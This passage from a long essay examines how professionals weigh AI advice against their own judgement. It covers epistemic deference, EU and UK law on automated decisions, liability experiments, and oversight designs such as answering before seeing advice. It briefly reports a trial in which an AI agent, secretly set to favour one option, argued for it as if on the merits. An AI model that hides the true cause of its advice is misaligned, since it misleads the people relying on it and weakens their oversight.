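3. If I weigh its verdict against my own judgement, I will sometimes still overrule it, and in those cases I will make mistakes at my own higher rate.
4. So I can match the authority's accuracy only by following it every time.

Zagzebski lets people keep their reasons in mind without weighing them, just as a driver who stops at a red light still knows that she is late but doesn't weigh her lateness against the law. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time, while people choose green only about 75% of the time, which would make them right about 62.5% of the time.

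The argument holds for people who have nothing to add, but professionals often have something to add. The well-calibrated doctor described earlier overruled an AI only when she felt sure. She did better than the AI alone, so always deferring to it would have made her less accurate. Her confidence was relevant information, so the second premise was false. Raz's advice would have been right for the overconfident doctor, whose confidence was much less informative.

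Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) applies pre-emption to AI. It draws on Rico Hauswald's argument that some systems may qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities" because authority depends on being in a better position to provide knowledge. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that even a very accurate AI system can have genuine expertise. But Raz's argument for pre-emption depends only on error rates, so it would apply equally to an instrument that nobody would call an expert.

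As Pozzi and colleagues describe the case, the system is about as good as clinicians, so the first premise fails. If it were clearly better, pre-emption would require Dr Parker to accept its verdict and set aside what she had seen and heard at the bedside. Lange thinks users are especially likely to set aside their own reasons with AI because its record makes them assume it has already taken those reasons into account. If the system gives no explanation, a doctor who abandons her own reasons has no others to replace them.

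Lackey objects that pre-emption leaves people unable to reject outrageous claims. Her example is a churchgoer who regards her pastor as a moral authority and hears him say that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her evidence, she has no grounds left for disbelieving him. A doctor whose software recommended ten times the usual dose would be in the same position. *Preemptive Authority* replies that some outrageous expert judgements are true, so outrageousness alone is no reason to reject them, and that a defender of pre-emption can still explain why laypeople should reject others. This reply helps less with the doctor, who has the training to know that the dose is dangerous.

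Pre-emption also gives little help when authorities disagree. Lackey points out that if people must let one expert's word replace all their own evidence, they need to choose the right expert, and they may have no independent way to do so. A hospital with two diagnostic systems could face the same problem every day.

### If the system is an adviser

Lackey prefers to see experts as advisers, whose testimony is evidence to consider along with everything else one knows. An adviser's opinion can deserve great weight without making the other evidence irrelevant. On this view, Dr Parker would ask why the system recommends a full dose, whether its reasons still hold given what she knows about the patient, and whether they reveal something she missed.

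Lange develops a similar view for AI, in which users should defer to a proven system unless the question lies outside the area where the system has been validated, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has relevant evidence that the system probably didn't consider. Dr Parker meets the last condition. She may also meet the third, since she is comparably reliable.

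But professionals can nearly always claim to meet the last condition, much like the clinicians who made too many exceptions to formulas. A doctor can use Lange's conditions to decide when she may stop deferring, but she still has to judge how much the new fact should change her mind. The adviser view is right about what counts as evidence, and Raz's argument is a useful warning that people may weigh that evidence badly.

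Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the disagreement might lead Dr Parker to prescribe a shorter course of blood thinners. That may be sensible, but she would need a medical reason to think it suited this patient, because a treatment halfway between two recommendations isn't automatically a good compromise, even though an average of two estimates often is.

All these positions work best when a question has one correct answer. Dr Parker and the system both identify a clot, but one recommendation guards against the clot and the other against bleeding. Suppose everyone accepted that treatment would prevent serious harm from the clot in three of 100 such patients and cause serious bleeding in four. The choice would still depend on how bad each outcome was for this patient. A more accurate system could estimate these two figures better, and Dr Parker might reasonably adopt its estimates without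 argument, but they would not settle which risk the patient should take.

### How a conversational model compares with a colleague

Kempt and Nagel wrote about systems that returned a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Some methods could show which features had influenced the output, but Kempt and Nagel argued that these only gave doctors something to interpret. A colleague, by contrast, offers an argument. Conversational models now produce arguments too, and respond to objections, so this difference between an AI system and a colleague has narrowed a great deal.

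An adviser's stated reasons are not necessarily the ones that produced the advice. In the trial with 50 analysts, a coin flip determined which option the AI agent favoured, but the agent argued for it on its merits. The arguments could be sound, and an analyst could check them against the data, but they didn't explain why the agent was making that case instead of the opposite one. People also give misleading accounts of their own judgements, as the estate agents did when they denied that the listed price had swayed them. It is therefore safer to treat a stated reason, from a person or an algorithm, as a claim to check than as an account of how the advice was produced. An honest account of the cause would still be valuable, because it could expose a hidden instruction or show where the adviser was likely to go wrong next.

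A system's answers to questions are useful only if they depend on the evidence. Kempt and Nagel worried that a doctor who could adjust a system's settings would keep changing them until the output looked sensible to her. A conversation creates the same risk when a model changes its answers in response to a doctor's objections, whether or not they are good. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was much more likely to list the doctor's diagnoses when it was given them first. Letting the AI answer first creates a different risk. In a blog post, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel acknowledged that the doctor might work backwards from the machine's diagnosis to a justification for it.

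A good colleague also knows the limits of their competence and will sometimes say that a patient needs another specialist. Lange observes that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that help people spot an unreliable expert. Models can now output statements of doubt, but these help only if they are stronger when the model is more likely to be wrong, and somebody has to measure that. People's failures are often easier to see than a model's. Elga's forecaster might be obviously drunk, whereas the faulty scores in Allegheny County looked like any other scores.

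An algorithm's errors may be more independent of a doctor's than those of a colleague from the same department, who trained in the same tradition and heard the same account of the patient at the morning meeting. Pozzi and colleagues argue that doctors and AI systems notice different things and make different kinds of mistakes, so when they disagree, each may have only a partial view of the patient. But an algorithm that learned from expert opinions may also have learned the experts' shared mistakes, although Grote and Berens saw such training as a reason to trust it.

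No conversational model can bear blame. Kempt and Nagel illustrate why this matters with a doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion. The colleague, who has an excellent record, disagrees with her but dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel hold that she may not simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it.

The example is less clear than it looks, because the colleague's death removes both his explanation and his ability to answer for the diagnosis. Suppose he had left a letter explaining his reasons, and she checked them and found them convincing. She could surely adopt his diagnosis then, even though he still couldn't answer for it. Even without the letter, his record would make his opinion good evidence, so it would be odd to ignore it. Because he is dead, she alone must answer for the decision. That gives her a reason to understand it,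 but it doesn't make his diagnosis less likely to be right.

### Judging a person on their own facts

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, has argued that having a person make the decision in courts and welfare offices also serves individual justice, the principle that a decision about someone should rest on the merits of their own case. An algorithm generalises from earlier cases that resembled the current one in the recorded data, but a person with discretion can notice a circumstance nobody anticipated and decide that it matters. On this argument, a family with a high risk score can object to an automatic investigation even if the score is accurate on average, because nobody has considered whether it fits them.

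Human discretion can be inconsistent and biased. Bail judges became stricter with defendants after an unrelated person committed a serious crime. A Dutch official who gave a girl a smaller student grant because she could sew was looking at the facts of her case. But justice also requires officials to pick relevant facts and give them the same weight in other people's cases, and a consistent algorithm may do this better.

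People generalise from past cases too, and language models can read detailed notes about unusual circumstances, so human and algorithmic judgement differ less than they did. But a family may want more than an assessment that includes the unusual facts, such as the chance to put its case to somebody who can change the decision and owes it an explanation. An official who simply accepts the score gives the family neither that hearing nor individual justice, even though a person formally made the decision.

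### What reliability can earn

A professional should weigh advice by how accurate it is and what it adds to her own evidence, and a machine can match a person on both. A blood test may change a doctor's mind more than any colleague could, though doctors don't regard the test as a colleague. An adviser who gives reasons and answers questions helps a professional judge how much weight the advice deserves, but a system with a well-tested record can deserve a lot of weight even if it does neither.

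A colleague's standing also depends on responsibility. Kempt and Nagel expect a doctor who gives a second opinion to take as much care as if the patient were their own, and to share responsibility for the diagnosis. That is why a doctor can say that she and a colleague decided together. Van Voorst argues that hospital staff and algorithms also decide jointly, and that rules based on an independent human overseer misdescribe the work. She may well be right about how the decisions are made, but the algorithm still can't share responsibility for them.

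If Dr Parker follows the system and the patient bleeds, the patient may ask why she prescribed blood thinners despite the patient's warning. The system's record could be part of a good answer, but she would also have to explain why she thought the clot was the greater danger for this patient. The law has its own rules about who is liable, and they may also apply to the hospital and the company that made the system.

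## Who answers for the decision, and what must human review amount to in law?

If Dr Parker's patient bled and sued, a court would have to decide whether the doctor had taken reasonable care. Someone refused a loan or a benefit may have a more basic complaint, that no human considered the case at all. Data protection law in Europe and Britain restricts such decisions, so courts and regulators have had to work out how much a human must contribute before a decision counts as human.

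### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by law, or has the person's explicit consent. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

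An organisation might try to escape this rule by having someone else take the final step. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, known as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score but treated the factors behind it and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the decisions.

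The court held that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges were worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally would not have the information to explain it.

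The ruling makes it harder for a company to avoid responsibility by calling its output mere advice. The Polish job centres, where clerks almost never changed the computer's profile, could be challenged on the same reasoning. But the judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another, and it set no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong.

A required override rate would be a poor test of human review. Green (2022) points out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is automated. Suppose a system is right in 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A perfect reviewer would override it five times. If a regulator expected 20 overrides, she would have to reverse 15 correct recommendations, and her accuracy would fall from 100% to 85%. A more informative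 test would be whether reviewers have the evidence, time and authority to reach a different answer, and whether they do so when the system is wrong.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22, and the new rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in it. A signature alone is therefore not enough, but the Act doesn't define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision came from profiling (using software to evaluate somebody's characteristics), and ministers can make regulations listing cases that do or don't qualify.

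The Act also permits more automation than the EU rule. It still restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Otherwise an organisation may generally automate a significant decision if it informs the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. Green objects to such rights because people have to ask for help after the decision has already harmed them, and many don't know how.

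The Act sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as entirely automated if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The Polish clerks would easily pass this test but might well fail the one for other organisations.

Employers seem to find the ordinary test hard to apply. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers that automate recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that they did not realise this. For example, if software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the other 100, the recruiter may feel in charge of the process, but no person took part in the 900 rejections. The ICO's *ADM impact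 assessment* (2026), which accompanies its draft guidance, also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Article 22 starts from the decision, whereas the EU's AI Act starts from the system. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many of those used in policing, courts, welfare and recruitment. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the companies that provide these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

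- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for failures
- "remain aware" of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- stop it safely

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

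None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly beforehand. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as welfare and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as certain medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Under the same regulation, organisations no longer have to ensure that employees understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support their learning.

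Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and requiring people to be aware of it is a modest demand. Pilots who knew better still acted on a false fire warning, and training did not fully protect doctors from a language model's mistakes. Much of the problem is also outside the provider's control. The provider can supply a clear screen and an override button, but the hospital or agency decides whether a reviewer has 30 seconds or 30 minutes for each case. The Act does separately require organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

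### A sentence that the score supposedly didn't change

American courts have tended to rely on the judge's discretion. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant challenged his sentence because the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores, as long as they used discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. It also required a list of concerns about COMPAS to accompany the score. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence regardless".

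Green finds this reasoning circular. Showing judges a score is pointless if it may inform only the sentences they would have passed anyway, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

The court's rule can be made more coherent than that. Suppose the other evidence would justify anything from four to six years in prison, and a high score persuades the judge to choose five rather than four. The score has influenced the sentence without determining it, much as a colleague's opinion might. But the defendant serves an extra year because of it, and the judge can truthfully tell an appeal court that the other evidence supported five years. This makes the rule very hard to enforce, particularly because people often give incomplete accounts of what influenced them, as the estate agents described earlier did.

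### Can people do what the rules expect?

Green's criticism extends beyond *Loomis*. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of public algorithms, including laws and guidance documents. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Those seven broadly agreed that reviewers must be free to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must consider all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm.

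Green argues that people mostly can't provide this protection. Being free to override an algorithm doesn't help if people override it badly. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and even people who don't defer to a risk score tend to give risk more weight after seeing one. He also points to an old irony of automation, that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes.

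His other charge is that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. The Austrian employment service praised the algorithm it used to assess jobseekers as objective and precise. When critics pointed out its limitations, the service avoided answering for them by describing the algorithm as a mere "second opinion" that staff would review.

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. He would ban some uses, including facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much individual discretion the decision requires.

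| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm involved only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes all or most of the decision | People decide, with the algorithm involved only where research shows a benefit |

The agency would have to test any combination of people and algorithms it planned to use, perhaps with members of the public first and then with its own staff. It would publish the results and obtain democratic approval. Green's model for a city is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the advice.

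The demand for testing is the strongest part of Green's proposal. His pessimism about reviewers now needs some qualification, because the Colorado child protection teams, studied after he wrote, did at least about as well with a score as the algorithm would have done alone. Green also argues that if officials don't trust an algorithm without many overrides, they should improve it or drop it. That doesn't follow when people and the algorithm make different mistakes, since the two together can be more accurate than either alone. His default of leaving decisions to people also has a drawback. Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did worse than an algorithm, and nobody had asked for proof of their accuracy before they started. Green replies that agencies can pursue other reforms rather than keep the status quo.

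Others accept much of his evidence but want better-designed oversight. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that lawmakers often add a person to a system without deciding what that person is for. The purpose might be to catch errors, give reasons, protect the dignity of the people affected, slow the process down, or take responsibility. A reviewer who rarely corrects an error might still give a family a proper hearing. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify the role and regulate the person and the machine as one system, as they do with railways and nuclear reactors.

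*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes that an overseer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on their own decision, and intentions that fit the role. A tired reviewer with an override button has the power to change what happens but may lack the self-control. Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, adds that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives, so institutions should build in checks on them too.

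### Blame for the person nearest the system

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

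Green gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed. What failed was a horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, officers would have to reject 24 of every 25 matches to avoid pursuing the wrong person.

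The officers could have investigated more thoroughly, as Green accepts, for example by checking the suspect's whereabouts. But the city's police leaders chose an unreliable system and decided how officers would use it. Blaming only the detective would leave the next detective with the same system and much the same chance of error. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise describes failures beyond the control of the person in the process, which suggests that a court should find out what that person could have prevented.

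Automation can also act as a "moral buffer" that makes operators feel less responsible, according to research that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc discuss. Managers may therefore hold staff responsible for decisions that the staff didn't feel responsible for when they made them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A discriminatory algorithm was only part of the scandal that brought down the Dutch government in 2021, though accounts often focus on the algorithm.

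From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications for childcare benefit to examine. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, so it selected more applications from foreign residents for officials to check for errors and fraud. The model did not decide how much a family had to repay.

Officials reviewed the selected cases, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they were not told why an application had scored highly. They could not tell a suspicious claim from one that the model had picked partly because of nationality, and they had reason to assume that something was wrong with any selected claim. Officials also caused harm without the model. A separate anti-fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the childminding agencies they used.

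The debts were so large mostly because of how officials and judges read the law. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority reclaimed the entire benefit. For example, a family that had received €12,000 but had no receipt for €300 of its own contribution could owe all €12,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019, so appeals seldom helped.

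Removing nationality from the model would have ended one form of discrimination, but the next family selected would still have received the same ruinous bill. A right to override the score would not have prevented that either. The official needed to know why the model had selected the case and to have the legal discretion not to impose such a bill over a missing receipt.

### How liability can reward deference

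Professionals who expect to answer for a mistake may choose the decision easiest to defend. Two experiments with members of the public acting as jurors suggest how AI advice affects that choice.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting a recommendation of standard care than for rejecting it. Rejecting a recommendation of unusual care and giving standard care instead gave the doctor no similar protection.

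Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often when an AI had detected the abnormality than when the AI had also missed it. The radiologist's mistake was the same in both versions, but it looked more avoidable when the AI had been right.

This can give a doctor a reason to defer to an AI even when deferring is worse for the patient. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree, exactly one of them is right, and every mistake leads to a lawsuit. Suppose also that juries find against doctors in 70% of cases where they wrongly rejected the AI's advice and 50% of cases where they wrongly followed it. The doctor thinks there is a 55% chance that she is right. If she keeps her own answer, her chance of losing a lawsuit is 45% × 70%, or 31.5%. If she follows the AI, it is 55% × 50%, or 27.5%.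 She is therefore legally safer following the AI, although she believes it is probably wrong. Her interests and the patient's coincide again only when she is more than about 58% sure of her own answer.

These jurors read short written scenarios, whereas a real court would hear expert witnesses and lawyers on both sides. The experiments also don't show that doctors practise differently as a result. But fear of being sued can matter even if lawsuits are rare, and a hospital that records only departures from AI advice would add to the pressure to follow it.

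### Telling doctors who is responsible

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested whether the way an organisation assigns responsibility changes how well doctors use advice. Liu and Wu randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and excluded nine who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each group. The physicians diagnosed ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination. For each case, they gave a first answer and a confidence rating, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from the language model GPT-5.2. They could change their answer if the model's diagnosis differed from it.

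One group read that the doctor was fully responsible for the result, and another read that the doctor and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A third group received reminders about responsibility specifically when they disagreed with the AI. The control group received none of these messages.

| Responsibility | Final diagnoses correct | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
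|---|---|---|
| No allocation (control) | 59% | 15 points |
| Doctor fully responsible | 60% | 19 points |
| Doctor and developers equally responsible | 50% | 38 points |
| Responsibility flagged at disagreements | 72% | 4 points |

Physicians who received reminders when disagreements arose got about one more case in ten right than the control group, though the true gain could plausibly be from 4 to 21 percentage points. Full responsibility made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that doctors will use AI well if they know they alone will be blamed. Physicians with equal responsibility were less accurate than the control group, but that difference could be due to chance. Their confidence, however, was clearly much further from their accuracy than the control group's was.

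Liu and Wu suggest that physicians who share responsibility may leave some of the thinking to the AI, though they did not measure this. The equal group and the group that received reminders changed their answers at similar rates, and more often than the other physicians. Since the groups' first answers were about equally accurate, the reminders may have helped physicians choose when to change their answers. Oddly, though, following a capable model more often didn't also help the equal group. With 24 people in each group, the result needs repeating before a hospital relies on it.

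Nobody in the experiment could be sued or disciplined, so it tested statements about responsibility rather than actual liability. The most successful arrangement also combined a message about responsibility with a prompt at a useful moment, so a simple reminder to recheck the case whenever the AI disagreed might have worked just as well.

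## Which working arrangements improve reliance on advice?

The reminders that helped physicians in Liu and Wu's experiment appeared only when the physician and the AI disagreed. An organisation can also change when its staff see advice, what comes with it, what they are held accountable for, and which cases they handle with the AI. Researchers have tested many such changes, and some that sound sensible have had little effect.

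### Answering before seeing the advice

Douglas County told its caseworkers to make a first assessment before opening the score. Researchers call a step like this cognitive forcing, because it is meant to make people think about the case instead of accepting the first plausible answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

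Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying AI advice. They showed online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time, suggested replacements and gave reasons. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often the 199 people in the analysis picked the right ingredient to remove.

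| | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Advice after a forcing step | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 48% of the time with a forcing step and 64% without one, but the two groups' overall accuracy was almost the same. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with a forcing step and 72% without one, so those with the step probably rejected some good advice too. A forcing step is therefore most useful where following bad advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice.

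The experiment found no significant difference between the three forcing steps, and people rated the system as more complex with each of them. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so an organisation that lets staff choose their preferred version may end up with a less safe one.

A recent test with medical participants was less encouraging. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then lowered its accuracy in stages. It classified 90% of the first ten recordings correctly, 60% of the next ten, then 50%, and finally none. Half the participants gave their own answer before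 seeing the AI's.

Answering first did not help. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. On the last ten, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, and those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time. The first answers were no less accurate than before, but participants had lost confidence in them, and this confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that when participants disagreed with the AI, they doubted themselves instead of the AI.

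Answering before seeing good advice can also make it less useful. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who read the AI's analysis first scored slightly higher than those who read it second. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians who had not yet formed a view but hardly helped those who had.

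The best reason to record a first answer may be that it shows what the advice changed. If people also rate their confidence, an organisation can see whether they adopt the advice in the right cases. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which 27 people's first answers differed from an AI's. They switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident and 36% when they were most confident. Switching more often when less confident is sensible if people's confidence reflects their accuracy, but this was no longer true of the people listening to heart recordings.

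This step matters more in the colleague model than in the tool model, because a professional without a view of her own has nothing to weigh the advice against. In the tool model, a lighter form of forcing may be enough. Allegheny's supervisors must give a reason for overriding a high-risk default but not for following it. The county could ask for a reason for following it in, say, one case in ten, so that agreeing is not always quicker.

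### Explanations that make checking easier

The form of an explanation partly determines whether it helps people catch wrong advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong answer without reasons, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 76%. Adding written reasons made people more likely to follow wrong advice, while highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect. With written reasons alone, the tutors no longer had a detectable advantage over the public.

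Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people use an explanation when it saves them enough effort. They asked 340 online participants to find which of a maze's four exits was correct, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Half the participants also saw a highlighted route to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

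The highlighted route made no detectable difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, people shown the route followed wrong suggestions less often. Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation, presumably because following them took almost as much work as solving the maze. In a further small test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion.

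In the earlier example where one prompt in 100 was wrong, checking a prompt was worthwhile only if it took no more than 36 seconds. An explanation that cut the check from two minutes to 20 seconds would make it worthwhile.

The mazes were a favourable test, though, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake. A language model can give a wrong diagnosis with plausible-looking reasons. Spitzer and colleagues tested this harder situation with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. Some had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats.

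| What radiologists saw | AI's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5 points higher | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% | 2.5 points higher | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12 points higher | 30% |

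Only the 12-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Part of their advantage may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning format, but one limited to cases where GPT-4 did equally well in every format found no significant benefit.

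The list of five had the most surprising effect, because doctors normally consider several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. However, GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so a few unusual cases could have strongly affected these rates.

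Both models can include explanations, as long as the explanation leads to something the professional can check. Allegheny's faulty software treated some families as if they had no past records. If the screen had shown "previous reports: 0" beside the score, a screener with the family's file open could have seen the mistake at once, whereas several paragraphs about why the family seemed safe might have hidden it.

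### Showing uncertainty and known weaknesses

Another approach is to show people how reliable the advice is. Suppose an AI reports high confidence in 80 of every 100 cases and is right in 98% of them. It is right in 58% of the other 20, so its overall accuracy is 90%. A doctor who is right 75% of the time in both groups could follow the AI when it reports high confidence and use her own judgement otherwise. She would then be right about 93% of the time.

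Cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for the doctor. A low-confidence warning is a good reason to order another test or ask someone else, but it doesn't show that the doctor's own answer is better.

In the experiment with meals, Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants the AI's reasons and, only when the AI was uncertain, a message stating how confident it was. These participants did not do significantly better than those who saw the reasons alone. The message may not have helped much because it gave participants a reason to be careful but did not show which ingredient the AI had missed.

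Quoting a single accuracy figure can even do harm. Schlicker and colleagues think that quoting 96% accuracy may have led participants to trust the AI over their own judgment as it failed. The figure described the system's performance in earlier tests and stayed the same however badly the system was working that day.

Warnings about known weaknesses have a similar problem if they are too general. A judge can't learn from the list of concerns that Wisconsin requires with a COMPAS score whether a particular defendant's score is too high, or by how much. A more useful warning would appear only on affected cases and specify what is missing, such as "This score does not include the family's records from Ohio". In the tool model, the software could also remove the default from such cases. In the colleague model, the warning serves the same purpose as a colleague admitting that they haven't seen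 the whole file.

### Accountability, feedback and training

People may check advice more carefully if they expect to answer for the result, but the evidence suggests that this depends on what they have to answer for and whether they take it seriously. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots in simulated flights and found that holding them accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but this may be because conscientious pilots tend both to feel accountable and to check more.

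Experiments with students have had more positive results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer automation-related errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were accountable for their performance.

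Money can have a similar effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly, and people followed wrong suggestions less often at the higher rate. In all these cases, the reward or scrutiny depended on getting the answer right. An agency that questions staff only about their overrides holds them accountable for disagreeing with the advice rather than for accuracy. This is a particular danger in the tool model, because overrides are the easiest decisions to find in the records.

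Accountability for accuracy requires some way of learning how decisions turned out. Radiologists in breast cancer screening get this feedback when they recall a woman for more tests. In a Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI detected 20% more cancers than those without it among the first 80,000 women, and by the end of the trial the difference was 29%. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, suggest that the difference may have grown because the radiologists learned to work with the AI and came to trust it more as they saw the results of recalls. The trial did not test this explanation, and radiologists learn nothing from recalls about the cancers they missed.

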